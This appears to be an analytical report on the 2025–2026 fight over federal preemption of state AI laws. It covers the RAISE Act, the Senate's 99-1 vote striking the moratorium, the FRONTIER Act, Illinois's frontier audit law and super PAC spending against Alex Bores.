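Supporters of preemption make their best case on frontier AI, the subject of the RAISE Act. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so protection should not depend on a person's zip code. Thierer argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. He would let states regulate AI in areas like policing, schools and elections, but frontier models are first on his list for preemption.

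Fu and Phillips-Robins thought broad preemption was unnecessary, but they too saw the strongest case for federal rules in model development. A model costs a lot to develop but relatively little to serve to each extra customer, and the product is much the same everywhere. Bores also wants most AI rules to be federal, so he differs from the more moderate supporters of preemption mainly on whether states should act first and whether they may go further afterward.

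The argument about China is harder to test. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the GAAIA draft, warned in a statement in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that fifty different state laws could make the United States fall behind. Thierer pointed to Europe, where he blames heavy regulation for a weak digital economy. But Europe is a poor guide to the effects of the RAISE Act, because CSIS found that EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law. Gounardes and Bores said in December 2025 that the act would strengthen the American industry, but they offered no evidence either.

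Bores mostly answered Leading the Future by questioning its honesty. "They don't want a national standard," he told NBC News. He told the New York Editorial Board that if the group's donors truly wanted a national framework, they would support him, because he was proposing one. That doesn't follow, because the donors could want a much lighter framework than his. The accusation also doesn't fit Obernolte and Trahan, who proposed a national standard.

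## Did the organizing change what happened?

State lawmakers probably helped defeat the moratorium in July 2025, but they were part of a much larger campaign, and Republican governors and conservative activists seem to have mattered more. Congress has not enacted preemption of state AI laws since. No senator is known to have credited Bores with either outcome. The only decision Bores attributes to his group chat concerned the text of the RAISE Act.

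### How the Senate dropped the moratorium

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had tied the moratorium to broadband money to satisfy the Senate's budget rules. That backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). The bill provided $500 million for AI deployment, but advocacy groups warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion BEAD broadband program. The warning led to closer scrutiny by the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules.

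Cantwell's most important ally was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect the ELVIS Act, her state's law against imitating performers' voices. On June 18 the two senators held a press conference with Washington's Democratic attorney general and Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti. Skrmetti said the ten-year moratorium would leave people "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech." In late June Cantwell's office released statements and letters from hundreds of organizations and elected officials, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

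The state lawmakers' letters were part of this effort. The Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, published with the June press conference, lists as opponents the 260 lawmakers who signed the first national letter and lawmakers from seven individual states, including New York. The New York entry is the closest known link between Bores and the Senate vote. It probably refers to Gonzalez's letter, which Bores signed, but Cantwell's office did not name him. The Spokesman-Review quoted the national letter in its report on the campaign, and the legal blog Inside Privacy mentioned legislators from all 50 states alongside 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

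On the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years. It would also have exempted laws on child safety and performers' voices, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock works, thought this condition would probably defeat the exemption. A law like the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. More than 130 organizations made the same argument about child safety laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

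Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment on June 30 to remove the moratorium. That evening Blackburn abandoned her deal, calling its language "unacceptable", as News From The States reported. She then joined Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in sponsoring an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1.

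The result was less certain than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, thought until hours before the vote that it might survive.

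"Easily" is doubtful, though. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and News From The States expected three Republicans, Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson, to vote against the moratorium. If Collins and every Democrat had also voted against it, it would have failed even with Blackburn's support.

### Who gets the credit

Axios credited governors, state legislators, attorneys general from both parties, conservative commentators, religious organizations, unions and more than 100 consumer and children's groups. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) gave most of the credit to conservatives. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators, and said he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, opposed the moratorium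 too.

Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led a letter from a majority of Republican governors. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, had sued a chatbot's maker over the suicide of her son, the Florida 14-year-old mentioned in Gonzalez's letter.

Some state lawmakers had more direct access to key senators. Texas state representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, told Privacy Daily that he had taken his objections to Cornyn and to Cruz's staff (*State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*, 2025). Texas state senator Angela Paxton, also a Republican, wrote to both Cornyn and Cruz.

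The best evidence that state lawmakers influenced the outcome is Blackburn's explanation of why the deal failed. She said the senators could not find a compromise that would protect "our governors, our state legislators, our attorney generals", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. She may have been listing allies after the fact, but her change of mind ended the negotiations.

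Bores, a Democratic New York lawmaker with a frontier AI bill of his own, was badly placed to influence Republicans like her. Some supporters of the moratorium used New York as an argument for it. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that it would stop "blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to China. The national letter, with its 130 Republican signers, was better suited to persuading Republican senators.

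### The defense bill and the order's first year

House Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the NDAA in December 2025, soon after 280 state lawmakers wrote to oppose it. The letter may have helped. But the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and 99 senators had voted to remove the moratorium five months earlier, so the leaders had good reasons to drop preemption even without the letter. Bores's part in this, if any, is unknown.

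Trump's executive order has had its clearest effect in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department challenged the state's 2024 AI Act in court. Colorado rewrote the act before any judge ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. Colorado had already delayed the original act in 2025, so the lawsuits were not the only cause of the rewrite, but they make Colorado a weaker example of a state correcting its own mistakes.

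The order did not stop other states from passing AI laws. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. Illinois passed its frontier AI law the same year. By late November 2026, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC had won a court ruling that federal law overrides a state AI law. EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

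### Where the House bill stands

When Obernolte and Trahan released the GAAIA draft, groups representing industry, civil society and labor all objected to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The 203 state lawmakers sent their letter two days after that article appeared. Five weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the much narrower FRONTIER Act with two more sponsors from each party.

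One of them, the California Democrat Scott Peters, said he had backed the draft so that Congress could develop a better bill. He credited the improvement to "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He did not mention state lawmakers, though ARI, which had organized their letter, is a civil society group.

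Trahan's November 19 proposal to let more protective state laws stand came closer to what the signers wanted. A federal minimum of this kind is also close to what Bores has said he would accept.

Trahan's shift is the strongest evidence, after the Senate vote, that the organizing worked. The campaign against GAAIA concentrated on her state, and she then moved twice toward the campaign's position. But she proposed the floor about two weeks after Democrats won the House, when she could expect to need fewer Republican votes. It isn't clear whether Obernolte accepts the change.

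The bill has made no progress since July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only its introduction and referral to two House committees on the same day. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Trahan has not released the full text of her new version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

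The outlet also asked who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". For the RAISE Act, whether it is more protective could vary by duty. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets the same basic deadlines for reporting safety incidents as New York's law, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

Industry groups still want a single national standard. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. A federal floor would give companies less of what they want, since California or New York could still set stricter rules.

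### The audit section Bores left out

The RAISE Act lacks an audit requirement partly because of the Frontier AI Legislators chat. Bores told Axios that he and Gounardes were left with a section on third-party audits that they considered "weakened". They removed it and saved the subject for another bill. Members of the chat had worried that the weak version would become a ceiling for audit laws in other states.

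They meant a political ceiling, because New York's law could not have legally prevented Illinois or California from requiring stronger audits. But a lobbyist in Illinois could have argued that New York, with one of the strongest AI laws in the country, had settled for a weak audit rule and that Illinois should do the same. Bores said the chat helped him and Gounardes think about where lobbyists "would use provisions against us in other places".

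Illinois then passed SB 315, which was signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). This is what one would expect if the chat's strategy had worked. One of the chat's nine members was from Illinois, and SB 315's sponsors, Didech and Edly-Allen, later joined Bores in the September statement.

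Still, no known source links the Illinois requirement to New York's decision. Axios reported on the chat four months before SB 315 became law and did not identify the Illinois member. Didech and Edly-Allen might have insisted on audits whatever New York did, and they might even have built on a weak audit rule in New York. Bores is the only person who has publicly described the decision, and he said the chat's concerns were only part of the reason.

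The decision also had a downside, because New York still has no audit requirement and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop it from adding one. If Congress had passed that version, Bores and Gounardes could have lost the chance to pass the separate bill they had in mind. Trahan's floor would probably let New York require audits stricter than the federal ones.

### The campaign against Bores

By June 2026, Leading the Future had spent more than $7.6 million against Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores put the total at $10 million that month. Politico described the strategy as an attempt to hurt him so badly that other politicians would avoid regulating AI.

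Bores had wealthy supporters too. The New York Times counted $6.5 million from four super PACs that supported him or attacked his opponents. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, committed $3.5 million to counter the attack ads. Another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, received money from groups including the American Federation of Teachers.

Jobs and Democracy PAC also backed Bores. It is aligned with Public First Action, a nonprofit that received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, though Anthropic said the money could not go to federal election activity. Because of this link to Anthropic, several news outlets treated the primary as a contest between rival parts of the AI industry.

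Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in a field that also included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer well known for criticizing Trump. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation. Leading the Future may have kept Bores from winning the seat, but the winner had supported the same law.

Even so, the campaign could have frightened other lawmakers. A state legislator thinking of running for Congress could see that sponsoring an AI safety bill might bring millions of dollars in attack ads, and few could count on donors like Larsen to pay for a response. Axios reported in March that AI super PACs were also spending record amounts against state candidates who favored tougher rules. If legislators decided not to introduce bills as a result, there would be little public record of it.

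Fewer people signed the national letter in June 2026 than in November 2025, but almost the whole drop was among Democrats. Fear of the super PAC is a less likely explanation than the GAAIA draft itself, which a Democrat had co-written and which offered federal rules in return for preemption. The organizers also had less than two weeks after the draft's release to collect signatures.

Other evidence suggests that the campaign deterred few people who were already leading on AI. Illinois enacted its audit requirement within weeks of Bores's defeat. Gounardes, Wiener, Didech and Edly-Allen all signed the September statement, which called for AI companies to do more than the four lawmakers' own laws required. The attack ads also made Bores much better known nationally than a second-term Assemblymember usually is, which probably helped him raise $10 million for Who Decides.

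The November 2026 elections fit this reading better than the first. "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favoring AI safety had done well. Lawmakers who had watched the New York primary now had examples of industry money failing. But the article also found that AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won widely that month for other reasons, so the results show that a candidate could support AI regulation and win, but they are much weaker evidence about whether supporting it helped.
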